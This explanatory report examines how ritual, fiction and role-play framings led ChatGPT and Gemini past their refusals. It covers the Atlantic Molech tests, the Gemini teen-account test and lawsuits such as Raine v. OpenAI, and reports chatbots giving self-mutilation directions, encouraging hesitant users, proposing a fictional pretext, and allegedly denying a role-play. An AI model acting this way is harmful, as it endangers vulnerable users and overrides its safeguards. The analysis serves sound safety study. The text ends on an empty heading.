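# Harmful chatbot responses to ritual, role-play and self-harm prompts, and why framing changes what models say

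## How chatbots learn to refuse, and what a framing is

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train their chatbots to withhold certain information, including instructions for self-harm. Yet a chatbot that declines a direct request sometimes gives the same information when the user asks for it as part of a story, a research question or (in conversations that The Atlantic reported in July 2025) a religious ritual. The information is just as dangerous to a person who might act on it, however the request was framed. A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour, and elsewhere can ask local emergency or health services for a crisis line.

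### From predicting text to declining a request

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, is first trained to predict text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text in keeping with how it began, such as by adding further steps to a recipe. It has also absorbed a good deal of dangerous information from the writing.

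A second stage turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers collect example conversations with good replies and train the model to imitate them. Then the model produces several replies to the same message, human raters or an automated grader judge which are better, and a procedure called reinforcement learning makes replies like those more probable. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model which requests to decline or answer with care. For a direct question about suicide, the highly rated reply is a refusal with a crisis referral, which directs the person to a helpline, an emergency service or someone they trust.

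The same stage also rewards following instructions, matching the user's tone and keeping a story going. Safety training can therefore fail when a message triggers conflicting tendencies, which researchers call competing objectives. It can also fail when a message falls outside anything the safety examples covered, which they call mismatched generalisation. The assistant is itself a kind of role. OpenAI (2025) explained in the April 11 version of its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, that its models can continue any input but that it has fine-tuned them on conversations in which they play one participant, "the assistant". A user can ask for a different persona.

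### The layers around the model

ChatGPT consists of more than the model. OpenAI can begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users typically do not see, and a business that builds its own app on the model can add instructions too. Separate models called classifiers label messages or replies as risky, and can block a reply or redirect the conversation. Staff can review reports and act against accounts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also lists memory, users' custom instructions and monitoring among the parts of the system that the Spec does not describe.

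Each layer has its own weak points. A classifier needs a definition of what it should detect. In guidance for developers who build products for teenagers, OpenAI warned that poorly drawn definitions can leave gaps in protection or filter far too much. For example, a rule that flags every mention of blood in a religious context would also flag many ordinary questions from theology students. Long conversations can also cause problems. OpenAI noted in the April 2025 Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts the history and keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know this has happened. An early remark about feeling hopeless could be lost this way.

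A harmful reply that reaches a user has passed every active layer, and a screenshot cannot show which layer should have stopped it. Researchers who test a model through the API, the interface for software developers, may be testing it without some of the layers that surround ChatGPT.

### Four types of framing

A framing is the context a user puts around a request without changing the information sought. The framing effect is the change in how often a model gives harmful content when only the framing changes. For example, using invented numbers, if a model gives harmful content in response to 2 of 100 direct requests and 30 of 100 requests for the same information inside a story, the story's framing effect is 28 percentage points. Changing only the framing is harder than it seems because people who rewrite a request as fiction often ask for something slightly different.

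In a ritual or religious framing, the user presents the act as part of a rite, an offering or a spiritual practice, and the chatbot may start to speak as a guide or celebrant. Fiction and role-play are similar to each other, but in fiction the assistant writes as the author, while in role-play the user wants it to speak as a character, who may have no reason to mention a helpline.

Academic and hypothetical framings make the question impersonal. The user says they are writing a paper, or asks what would happen in principle. In a professional framing, the user claims a job in which the question would be ordinary, such as nurse, counsellor or content moderator. Real conversations mix these types and tend to be multi-turn, meaning they run over several exchanges in which earlier messages should affect later answers. A conversation can therefore start as coursework and become personal.

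Researchers call a prompt or conversation a jailbreak if it gets a model to give content its safety training was meant to withhold. Many people who write jailbreaks do so on purpose, but a user can use the same framing, even the same words, without meaning to trick the model. They may be sincerely curious about a ritual, or may be at risk and find it easier to ask about a character than about themselves.

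### Why a developer cannot ban them all

Most people who use these framings have good reasons. Novelists write about suicide. Clinicians need to know what a patient may have done, sometimes quickly and in detail. Historians of religion study practices that involve injury, and a bereaved family may want to understand an official report on the death. A chatbot that declined all of these requests would be over-refusing, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

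The model has little information with which to tell these people apart. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 account of the Spec that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. It cannot check a nursing licence, so if it gives an answer to users who say they are nurses, anyone can get that answer by making the same claim. OpenAI recognised a similar problem with political persuasion in the April 2025 Spec, where it explained that the assistant should not tailor persuasion even to users who describe themselves and ask for it, because a manipulator could pose as the person he wants to persuade.

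Most of these askers rarely need the operational detail. A scene in a novel can convey despair and its aftermath without working as instructions, and a historian mostly wants meaning and context. The clinician is a harder case, because the detail may be what they need. For the others, a developer can aim to train the model to answer the question and leave out the dangerous part. The model must then recognize which part is dangerous, even when the surrounding text is about something else.

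### What OpenAI's rules said in mid-2025

The April 11 version of the Model Spec was current when The Atlantic published its report. In it, OpenAI put the self-harm rule at "platform" level, its highest level of authority, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". It should also tell the user that they are not alone, and advise immediate help if danger is imminent. OpenAI's only example was a direct question about suicide, a kind of request that ChatGPT already handled well, and the right reply was a refusal with a crisis referral. The self-harm section had no exception for stories, rituals or research, and no warning about them.

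In other sections, OpenAI allowed erotica and extreme gore in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. It allowed no contextual exceptions for detailed, actionable steps that could harm people, even for informational or historical purposes. A writer could get a gruesome scene, but not one that contained a working procedure for causing harm. If a user wanted prohibited help with a permissible goal, the assistant was to decline that help and suggest other ways to reach the goal. OpenAI also told the assistant not to let users reinterpret the higher-level rules, including by trying to "confuse the assistant into role-playing a different persona".

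Under the written rules, then, a ritual or short-story framing did not make self-harm instructions acceptable. But in the same document, OpenAI also strongly encouraged the assistant to answer. Under the heading "Assume best intentions", it told the assistant never to refuse unless the rules required it, and to read ambiguous requests charitably. When a user might have illicit intent, the assistant was not to ask about that intent to decide whether to refuse.

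OpenAI also acknowledged that framing changes answers. It wrote that the assistant may sometimes provide "information that it would refuse to provide in a different framing", and gave an example about shoplifting that had also appeared in the first draft of the Spec in May 2024. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with theft, but should help a shopkeeper who asks what to watch for, even though a thief could use the answer. The shopkeeper in the example gets a list without detailed instructions, so the information is not quite the same, and a sensible person would want some sensitivity to framing.

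The company called the arrangement "not ideal" and classed the remaining risk as human misuse, which it could address by acting against the user's account. That reasoning works for shoplifting but works badly for self-harm, because the person who obtains the information is the one the rule is meant to protect, and closing their account afterwards protects nobody.

### How the rules have changed

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version renamed the top level of authority "root" and replaced the older style of refusal with safe completion, in which the model gives whatever help is safe and withholds the dangerous part.

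The October 27 revision is more directly relevant to framing. OpenAI (2025) kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm and extended the supportive response to cases where context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user never states an intention. In one new example, a user mentions a serious personal setback and then asks an innocent-looking shopping question. OpenAI labels it a violation to answer the question and ignore the implication. OpenAI also told the assistant to acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. The examples concern delusions and mania. Religious practice is neither, but the instruction is relevant to a chatbot that plays a spiritual guide and agrees with everything the user says. OpenAI kept the exception for gore but changed "creative" to "artistic".

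The quotations above come from the 2025 versions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around underlying values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists five: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Requests made inside a story or a ritual are difficult cases.

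### Rules for users under 18

OpenAI has been more explicit about teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 18, 2025) introduced Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17, in which OpenAI commits to putting teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". The company's release notes from the same day list what the assistant should refuse to take part in, including self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive role-play, and efforts to conceal harm.

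The principles also apply the limits for minors even when users frame prompts as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational", in the wording CDO Magazine quoted. Fox News reported the same of fictional, historical and educational framings. The quoted list does not mention ritual, though the refusal to take part in self-harm should cover it. The general self-harm section of October 2025 had no comparable sentence, so the rules for an adult's story and a teenager's story were worded differently.

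These limits depend on the system recognising a teenager. OpenAI explained in the December 2025 Spec, in the copy that CSDN hosts, that the system may signal to the model that the Under-18 Principles apply in a conversation. The company was then starting to roll out software that estimates users' ages, and planned to treat users as under 18 when it was unsure.

The update of August 18, 2026 dealt with relationships more than information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These rules go beyond the earlier block on romantic role-play and restrict the personas that ChatGPT can settle into during a long role-play. The company also placed users it believed to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT with protections on by default,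 and extended its safety notifications for parents to cover eating disorders.

### A written rule and a trained behaviour

OpenAI has described the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do. The Spec's rules don't control a conversation directly. Developers have to turn them into training examples and ratings, from which the model learns a tendency that can be strong in one context and weak in another.

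The company gave four reasons in March 2026 why its models fall short of the document. Training may lag behind a new rule, and it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts an existing one. It can never cover every situation users create. A model can also give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. The last two reasons are the most relevant to framing. A model that has learned to respond to crisis vocabulary rather than to the danger itself would pass a test made of direct questions, but could fail when the same request is phrased in the language of worship.

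Outside testing also found a gap between rule and behaviour. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but testers received no parental alerts after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts.

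OpenAI has also measured the gap. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations covering the text-only parts of the Spec and had a GPT-5 model grade the replies. GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement arises because the older models were trained under earlier versions of the rules, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The scores cover everything from honesty to prose style, so they are not rates of failure on self-harm. The test conversations are simple, everyday ones without adversarial or trick prompts, so a model could score well on them and still respond harmfully when a request is framed as a story or a ritual.

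## The ritual conversations reported in July 2025

The ritual conversations became public on July 24, 2025, when the journalist Lila Shroff described them in The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025). The story began with a tip from a reader who had been watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT for cultural background. If his account is accurate, he was not trying to jailbreak the chatbot. The conversation ended with a ritual offering, which alarmed him. The magazine kept him anonymous because he feared professional consequences, though he said he did not work in the tech industry.

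### From a history question to instructions

Shroff and two colleagues then tried it themselves, in separate chats. They opened with mild questions about Molech, demons and devils. ChatGPT began by explaining these subjects, but over further exchanges it wrote chants and invocations, designed altars, and described a ceremony lasting several days.

In her own conversation, The Atlantic's reporter asked ChatGPT for help creating an offering. It suggested mostly harmless objects, but one idea involved a minor self-injury. ChatGPT was therefore the first to bring up injury. When she chose that idea and asked a practical question about it, ChatGPT gave her instructions. It also gave her colleagues directions for other forms of self-mutilation. Some of the replies included medical-sounding cautions about physical danger while still providing help.

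When Shroff told ChatGPT that she was nervous, it gave her a calming exercise and cheered her on. When a colleague voiced the same worry, ChatGPT called it a healthy sign of taking the practice seriously. In both chats, it treated hesitation as something to overcome, although hesitation is an obvious point to stop and ask whether someone is all right.

ChatGPT also kept offering more, including printable documents, further rites and a calendar of future sessions, and it repeatedly told the reporters which phrase to type to receive the next ceremony. When one reporter remarked that it would make a good cult leader, ChatGPT offered another rite, meant to protect the user from blindly following any voice, including its own.

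In another exchange, a colleague asked whether a person could honourably end someone else's life. ChatGPT answered sometimes yes and sometimes no, cited sacrifices in ancient cultures, and described how a killer should behave towards the victim. It also suggested a small ceremony for someone who had already killed. This is disturbing, but the headline's "Instructions for Murder" overstates the evidence. The replies that Shroff quoted give qualified moral permission and describe some ceremonial conduct, but they don't include a method for killing a person. The self-harm replies did contain practical instructions.

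### What the replication establishes

Shroff wrote that she could easily re-create conversations "startlingly similar" to the reader's, and that she and her colleagues did so repeatedly on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT. So the reader did not invent the exchange, and one unlucky reply cannot explain it. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so a very rare failure would be hard to reproduce on demand.

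It is harder to say how rare these failures are, because Shroff did not report how many conversations the three reporters started. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of such conversations ended in instructions. If each reporter tried once, the chance that all three would succeed is about 1 in 8,000. If each tried 20 times, the chance that all three would succeed at least once is about 26%. The three successes are therefore consistent with either a common failure or a fairly uncommon one. The words "easily" and "repeatedly" suggest a common failure, at least for users who keep steering towards a ceremony, but they do not establish a rate.

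Retellings have tended to say how often an interest in Molech led to the ritual conversations, though Shroff gave no proportion. In *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice*, Landymore wrote for the news site Futurism that such an interest was enough "in most cases". Shroff cautioned that very few queries were likely to lead so easily to this kind of reply.

Her only comparison was a direct request for self-harm instructions, to which ChatGPT responded with information about a suicide and crisis hotline. This is the most useful observation in the article because it shows that the crisis response existed and that a user could reach it. But the comparison does not strictly measure a framing effect, because the direct request also differed from the ritual conversations in its wording and in what came before it. A cleaner comparison would have put the same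 final question at the end of two equally long conversations, one about Molech and one about something mundane, and repeated both many times.

The product was also changing, and Shroff did not name the model behind either version of ChatGPT. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a long blog post about mystical chatbot personas, dates one update to March 27, 2025, a feature for remembering past chats to April 10, and an "overly sycophantic" release to April 28. If a reporter had the memory feature switched on, an earlier ritual conversation could have influenced a later one, and the repeats would not have been independent.

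The article includes only excerpts, so readers cannot check how hard the reporters pushed between quoted replies. Shroff shared portions of the conversations with OpenAI and asked for an interview, which the company declined. The Atlantic disclosed that it has a corporate partnership with OpenAI. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship*, a summary with a discussion thread, adds that OpenAI told the magazine it was focused on addressing the issue. That line does not appear in the archived copy of the article, so the magazine probably added it later.

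The archived copy is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures. *Incident 1149* dates the event to July 22, 2025, and lists one report, Shroff's. The entry makes the case easier to find but adds no independent evidence. It includes the standard allegation that the system "harmed ChatGPT users", although the article describes no injury, only an alarmed reader and three journalists running a test. An automated classifier filed the case under exposure to toxic content, which fits the text ChatGPT produced but doesn't cover its encouragement, arguably the worse part.

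### Occult texts, flattery or a war game

Shroff offered two explanations. The training data presumably includes material about demonic self-mutilation, and she wrote that the experiments suggested the product's "top priority" was to keep people in conversation by cheering them on, whatever the subject. Landymore gave a similar account and added that chatbots are good at playing a part, in this case a cult leader.

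Louise Matsakis proposed a different origin in the WIRED article *The Real Demon Inside ChatGPT*. She argued that some of what looked like devil worship echoed the lore of Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game with a huge body of fiction, and that ChatGPT had stripped that lore of its context. Molech is a planet in the game's fiction.

Shroff also argued that someone who reads about Molech on Wikipedia or watches a video can judge the material partly by the site it appears on, and other people can flag it for removal. A user in a private chat has neither the surrounding page nor the other readers.

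These explanations answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. The words may have come from occult websites or game lore, while flattery or role-play may explain why ChatGPT offered them as advice to a nervous person. Game lore could supply a grand title for a ceremony, but it seems an unlikely source of medical-sounding cautions or reassurance tailored to the user's last message.

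None of them explains why ChatGPT referred Shroff to a crisis hotline when she asked directly, since it had the same training text and presumably the same tendency to please users. Its safety training probably covered plain requests better than ceremonial ones, a case of mismatched generalisation.

One reader in the Slashdot thread also guessed that developers had trained the model to respect religious rites but had failed to limit that respect to rites that exist. Another replied that this was definitely not the reason. Neither had any evidence. A third reader asked what ChatGPT would say about dangerous practices in traditional Christianity, which is more useful than either guess because someone could run that comparison.

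Several observations would separate the explanations:

- **Changing the name.** A tester could run the same conversation about Molech, about a god who does not appear in the game, and about an invented god. If game lore drives the replies, the game's vocabulary should disappear along with the name. If the instructions remain after the vocabulary has gone, the lore was decoration.
- **Changing the manner.** OpenAI could run the same conversation on versions of one model that it had trained to be more or less flattering. If flattery matters most, the encouragement and probably the instructions should become less frequent in the less flattering version.
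- **Tracing the text.** *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training documents, and shows the documents. It works on OLMo, a family of models whose full training data is available. OpenAI could build the same thing for ChatGPT, but outsiders without the training data cannot.

Even a matching phrase would need careful interpretation, because the same phrase can appear in a game manual and on many occult forums. A model can also imitate a style without copying any sentence.

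Some evidence already favours a general habit over a single source text as the explanation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* draws on a search of hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, and describes ChatGPT personas that used sigils, talked about a "Flame" and gave their users grand titles. Sigils and flames also feature in the Atlantic conversations, but these Reddit users were mostly discussing AI consciousness, and Molech is not among the themes described. Most cases started with GPT-4o, and they surged in early April 2025. An interest in mysticism was among the strongest predictors of who became involved.

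This suggests that ChatGPT in that period readily adopted a mystical persona whenever the subject allowed it. The evidence is only moderate, because the author looked for strange accounts and did not sample ordinary ones. Symbols and fire are also common in occult writing, so two independent sources could easily share them.

The Slashdot thread also contains the most common objection to the story, that ChatGPT merely repeated public information. Another reader answered that texts containing such information don't generally encourage readers to try what they describe. That seems right, since a book can't respond to a reader's nervousness with reassurance.

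### A similar test on Google's chatbot

Ten days before the Molech article, Shroff had published a test of Google's Gemini chatbot in The Atlantic, *Sexting with Gemini* (2025). She registered a Google account to a fictional 13-year-old, which automatically gave her the version of Gemini with protections for teenagers. Gemini declined her first, direct request for sexual talk but complied when she reframed it as giving examples or practising. The next day she gave it a task involving an existing erotic story and was then able to role-play sex with it, including a scene of sexual violence.

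As in the ritual case, the chatbot refused the plain request but complied with a reframed one. The harm was different, and so was the framing, which was fiction and role-play. Because two products from two companies failed in a similar way, a quirk specific to Molech or to ChatGPT is a less convincing explanation.

A Google spokesperson called the exchanges "far from typical interactions with Gemini" and told Shroff that they had required specific techniques and multiple attempts. Shroff answered that, apart from the story task, she had sent only short, informal messages. These descriptions can both be true, because most teenagers will not have this conversation, but one who wanted to would have needed no technical skill.

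Google added protections after learning of the test. When Shroff tried again a couple of weeks later, Gemini refused both the direct request and the story task. It refused again on a second new account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1157* dates the new protections to after the article's publication, but Shroff describes the retest in the article, so Google must have added them before it was published.

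The retest is an advantage over the ChatGPT report because it shows that Google closed the particular routes Shroff had used. It cannot show whether Google fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those routes, since she did not describe trying a new framing. Shroff used the phrase "whack-a-mole" to describe the industry's approach to product safety.

### No retest on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Molech conversations on a later version of ChatGPT. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports an informal test on ChatGPT 5 of a few prompts that users circulate to bring out mystical personas. About half still worked, but the test did not cover self-harm instructions.

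*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest controlled evidence on newer models. In the study, a language model played a distressed user over 16 turns, the last four of which disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others. Each simulated user had two versions with the same opening turns and the same planned course of distress, but only one version held a delusional belief, in some cases a spiritual or messianic one. The version without the delusion served as a control, which a press test lacks.

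The results varied widely by model. When the user expressed the delusional belief, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 affirmed it in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53% to 61%. In the conversations without a delusion, every model stayed below 6%, but part of that difference follows from the test's design, because a model can hardly affirm a belief that the user has not expressed.

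A fairer measure is whether the model directed the user to help. Aquilina and colleagues found that the models detected distress about equally often in both versions, but the delusional framing reduced how often they directed users to help by a factor of up to 4.5. The framing had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, which produced no replies in the basic setup that the automated grader scored as enabling harm.

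That is encouraging for OpenAI's newer models, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT would now answer a question about Molech. The simulated users were in obvious distress and believed what they were saying, whereas the reporters presented themselves as curious and a little nervous, which gives a model much less to react to. Aquilina and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and a minimal system prompt, not inside ChatGPT with its memory and classifiers.

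## Deaths and lawsuits in which fiction or role-play appears

The Molech conversations injured no one, as far as anyone has reported. Several families, though, have described deaths in which a chatbot was playing a role or the user had said he was writing fiction. Most of these accounts come from lawsuits, and no court has yet tested them. (Anyone in the United States who is struggling can call or text 988.)

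The fullest account concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant within months, and most of their case concerns that relationship. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he used, to keep people attached through a lasting memory, a humanlike manner and a habit of agreeing. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, discusses fiction in only a few paragraphs of its *First Amended Complaint*, but those paragraphs are probably the most direct evidence about framing in any of these cases.

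Around March 21, 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT answered a question from Raine about suicide, then volunteered further help if he was asking from a "writing or world-building angle". It added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When Raine asked something more specific, ChatGPT resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was creating a character, and ChatGPT accepted this and gave him the information.

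His earlier messages gave good reason to doubt that claim. In December 2024 he had told ChatGPT that the possibility of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. On March 10 he said that he often thought about killing himself and asked whether it would consider him suicidal. ChatGPT answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. Eleven days later, it accepted his one-sentence explanation about a character.

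People who jailbreak a chatbot normally introduce the framing themselves. Here ChatGPT suggested the fictional framing first, and the family's lawyers argue that this taught Raine how to get past a refusal. The order of events fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since he could easily have learned the workaround elsewhere. The suggestion would have been a reasonable reply to a novelist asking a general question, but it was dangerous here because of what Raine had already disclosed.

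Edelson PC also writes that ChatGPT had "the full history" of his suicidal thoughts when it answered. OpenAI's servers may have held that history, but the model could use only the text that the system gave it. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his main lifeline. OpenAI's records could show whether it had also carried forward the exchange of March 10. If it had, the model gave more weight to a new claim about a character than to an old disclosure. If it hadn't, safety training on fictional requests would not have fixed the problem, because the model lacked the facts that made the request alarming.

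The episode is in one way better evidence of a framing effect than The Atlantic's comparison, because the same user sought the same information within one conversation, and ChatGPT stopped refusing when he added a fictional purpose. But it happened only once, and replies vary by chance, so a tester would have to ask Raine's question many more times without the fictional purpose to make a proper comparison. The complaint also gives only a short bracketed summary of the refusal, so a reader can't tell how firmly ChatGPT declined.

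According to the complaint, OpenAI's separate moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family alleges that none of these flags stopped the conversations. A system that intervened only above 90% would have ignored about 94% of the flagged messages, but the other 23 were still chances to bring in a person. A classifier that scores each message on its own would also miss that someone who says he is a writer today described himself as suicidal last week.

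### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). They also wrote that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

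The two sides disagree less about the referrals than the headlines suggest. Edelson PC acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and suggested reaching out, but objects that it then continued with the subject. The total of 100 referrals is consistent with that account, and also with a chatbot that mostly behaved well and failed at a few terrible moments. If each referral answered a different flagged message, which neither side has claimed, ChatGPT would have given referrals for a little over a quarter of the flagged messages. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT gave dangerous information soon after a referral, as it allegedly did in the exchange about the character.

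The family's lawyers write that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. That count presumably includes every reply that urged him to get help, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

The earlier risk factors weaken any claim that ChatGPT created his suicidal thoughts. But if he had told ChatGPT about them before March 21, they strengthen the claim that it should not have accepted the fictional purpose. To establish causation, California law generally requires that a defendant's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, not its only cause, so a court could accept OpenAI's account of his history and still find against the company. It could also decide that his history is enough to explain the death without ChatGPT.

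OpenAI also attributed any harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to an account on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Falsely claiming to be writing fiction looks like misuse, but much less clearly so if the chatbot proposed the fiction. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the excerpt is fair, Edelson has the stronger argument on this episode, because OpenAI should have expected a user to accept its product's offer.

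The fairness of the excerpt is disputed. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In an update on December 17, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision about the rest.

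### A pretext or a relationship

Other deaths involve a role or a literary form in a different way. Some users rely on a pretext, giving a false purpose to get an answer that the chatbot would otherwise withhold. Others have a sincere relationship with a persona, talking to it at length because they want its company or advice, and may never encounter a refusal.

Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. She knew she was talking to software and did not use the role-play to disguise what she wanted from it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in a New York Times essay in August 2025. Reiley acknowledged that Harry gave some sound advice and urged her daughter to seek professional help. But she objected that a human therapist would have had to act on what Rottenberg disclosed, while Harry let her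 hide from everyone else how ill she was. A better filter for dangerous instructions would not have addressed that objection, which concerned the lack of human intervention.

In Gavalas v. Google, filed in federal court in California in March 2026, a father alleges that Gemini played his adult son's wife, drew the son into a long delusional plot, and encouraged his suicide. According to the lawsuit, the son lost track of the fact that he was in a story, and when he asked at one point whether they were role-playing, Gemini told him they were not. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. As in the Raine case, both accounts could be accurate about different moments. If Gemini did deny the role-play, though, that was a basic failure, because it left the user no way out of the fiction.

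The chatbot may also introduce the persona itself. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark existential ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The alleged exchange resembles the Molech conversations, in which a question about the ancient world turned into guidance from a persona the user had not requested.

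In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, by the public broadcaster KQED, Habib's father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That suggests a persistent theme, but both are standard terms in ancient ethics, and a harmless tutorial might repeat them as often. The timing is more informative, because the alleged disclosures began in late March 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A newer model presumably wrote the replies, so if the allegations hold up, the problem did not end with GPT-4o.

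The lawsuit over Austin Gordon's death fits neither description neatly. Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in late 2025, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death over a long and intimate series of conversations and turned a children's book he had loved into a lullaby about dying. Gordon did not have to claim a false purpose to get the lullaby. The text itself was the alleged harm, so a rule against practical instructions would not have covered it.

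A tester who suspects that a pretext changed a chatbot's answer can find the message where it changed, remove the claim and rerun the conversation. Harm from a long relationship with a chatbot is harder to test for because it may build up through agreement, secrecy and missed chances to involve another person, without any single reply that looks shocking. A tester would need long conversations and a way to score what the chatbot failed to do. Training a model to withhold dangerous details whatever the stated purpose should help against pretexts. A model in a long relationship also has to drop the persona when the user is in danger, even though the user has asked it to stay in character and may be relying on it.

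Raine's case contains both a relationship that his parents say lasted for months and a brief claim about a character near the end. His lawyers infer from his other messages that there was no character. They are probably right, but the claim may not have been a pretext, since a person in crisis can also be writing fiction.

### What a chat log can and cannot show

Chat logs are valuable because experiments rarely last as long as real use. Aquilina and colleagues' simulated conversations ran to 16 turns, whereas Raine's lawyers describe thousands of chats, rising from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. A short test can't reproduce a disclosure in December, a second in March and a fictional claim eleven days after that. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so many of the failures may occur in long exchanges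 that laboratory studies miss.

However, the public has only excerpts, which lawyers chose to win a case. The quotations are probably genuine, since OpenAI holds the originals and could easily expose a fabrication, but its public objection was about missing context. The excerpts may leave out occasions when ChatGPT refused a fictional request and kept refusing. The complaint would read the same whether ChatGPT accepted one in ten claims that a request was fictional or nine in ten, so the excerpts can't show whether the safeguard failed occasionally or barely existed.

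OpenAI, as the defendant, also selects its evidence. Its lawyers chose to cite the count of 100 referrals, which comes from transcripts that outsiders could not read at the time. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That request is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI's own filing.

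The lawsuits also can't be used to work out a rate. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In a group that size, many thousands of people will die by suicide every year whether or not a chatbot affects them, and a good number will have told it how they felt. A person's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore weak evidence about cause, while the content of the conversation is much stronger evidence.

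The number of lawsuits could also be far lower than the number of harmful conversations. Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told him only because they searched his devices after he died. Other families may never look, or may find nothing because the user deleted the chats. Lawsuits also don't record the benefits, such as when a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline. If the excerpts are accurate, the cases can establish that a particular failure happened to a real user at risk. That is useful to know even without a rate, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users with care.

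### The litigation in December 2026

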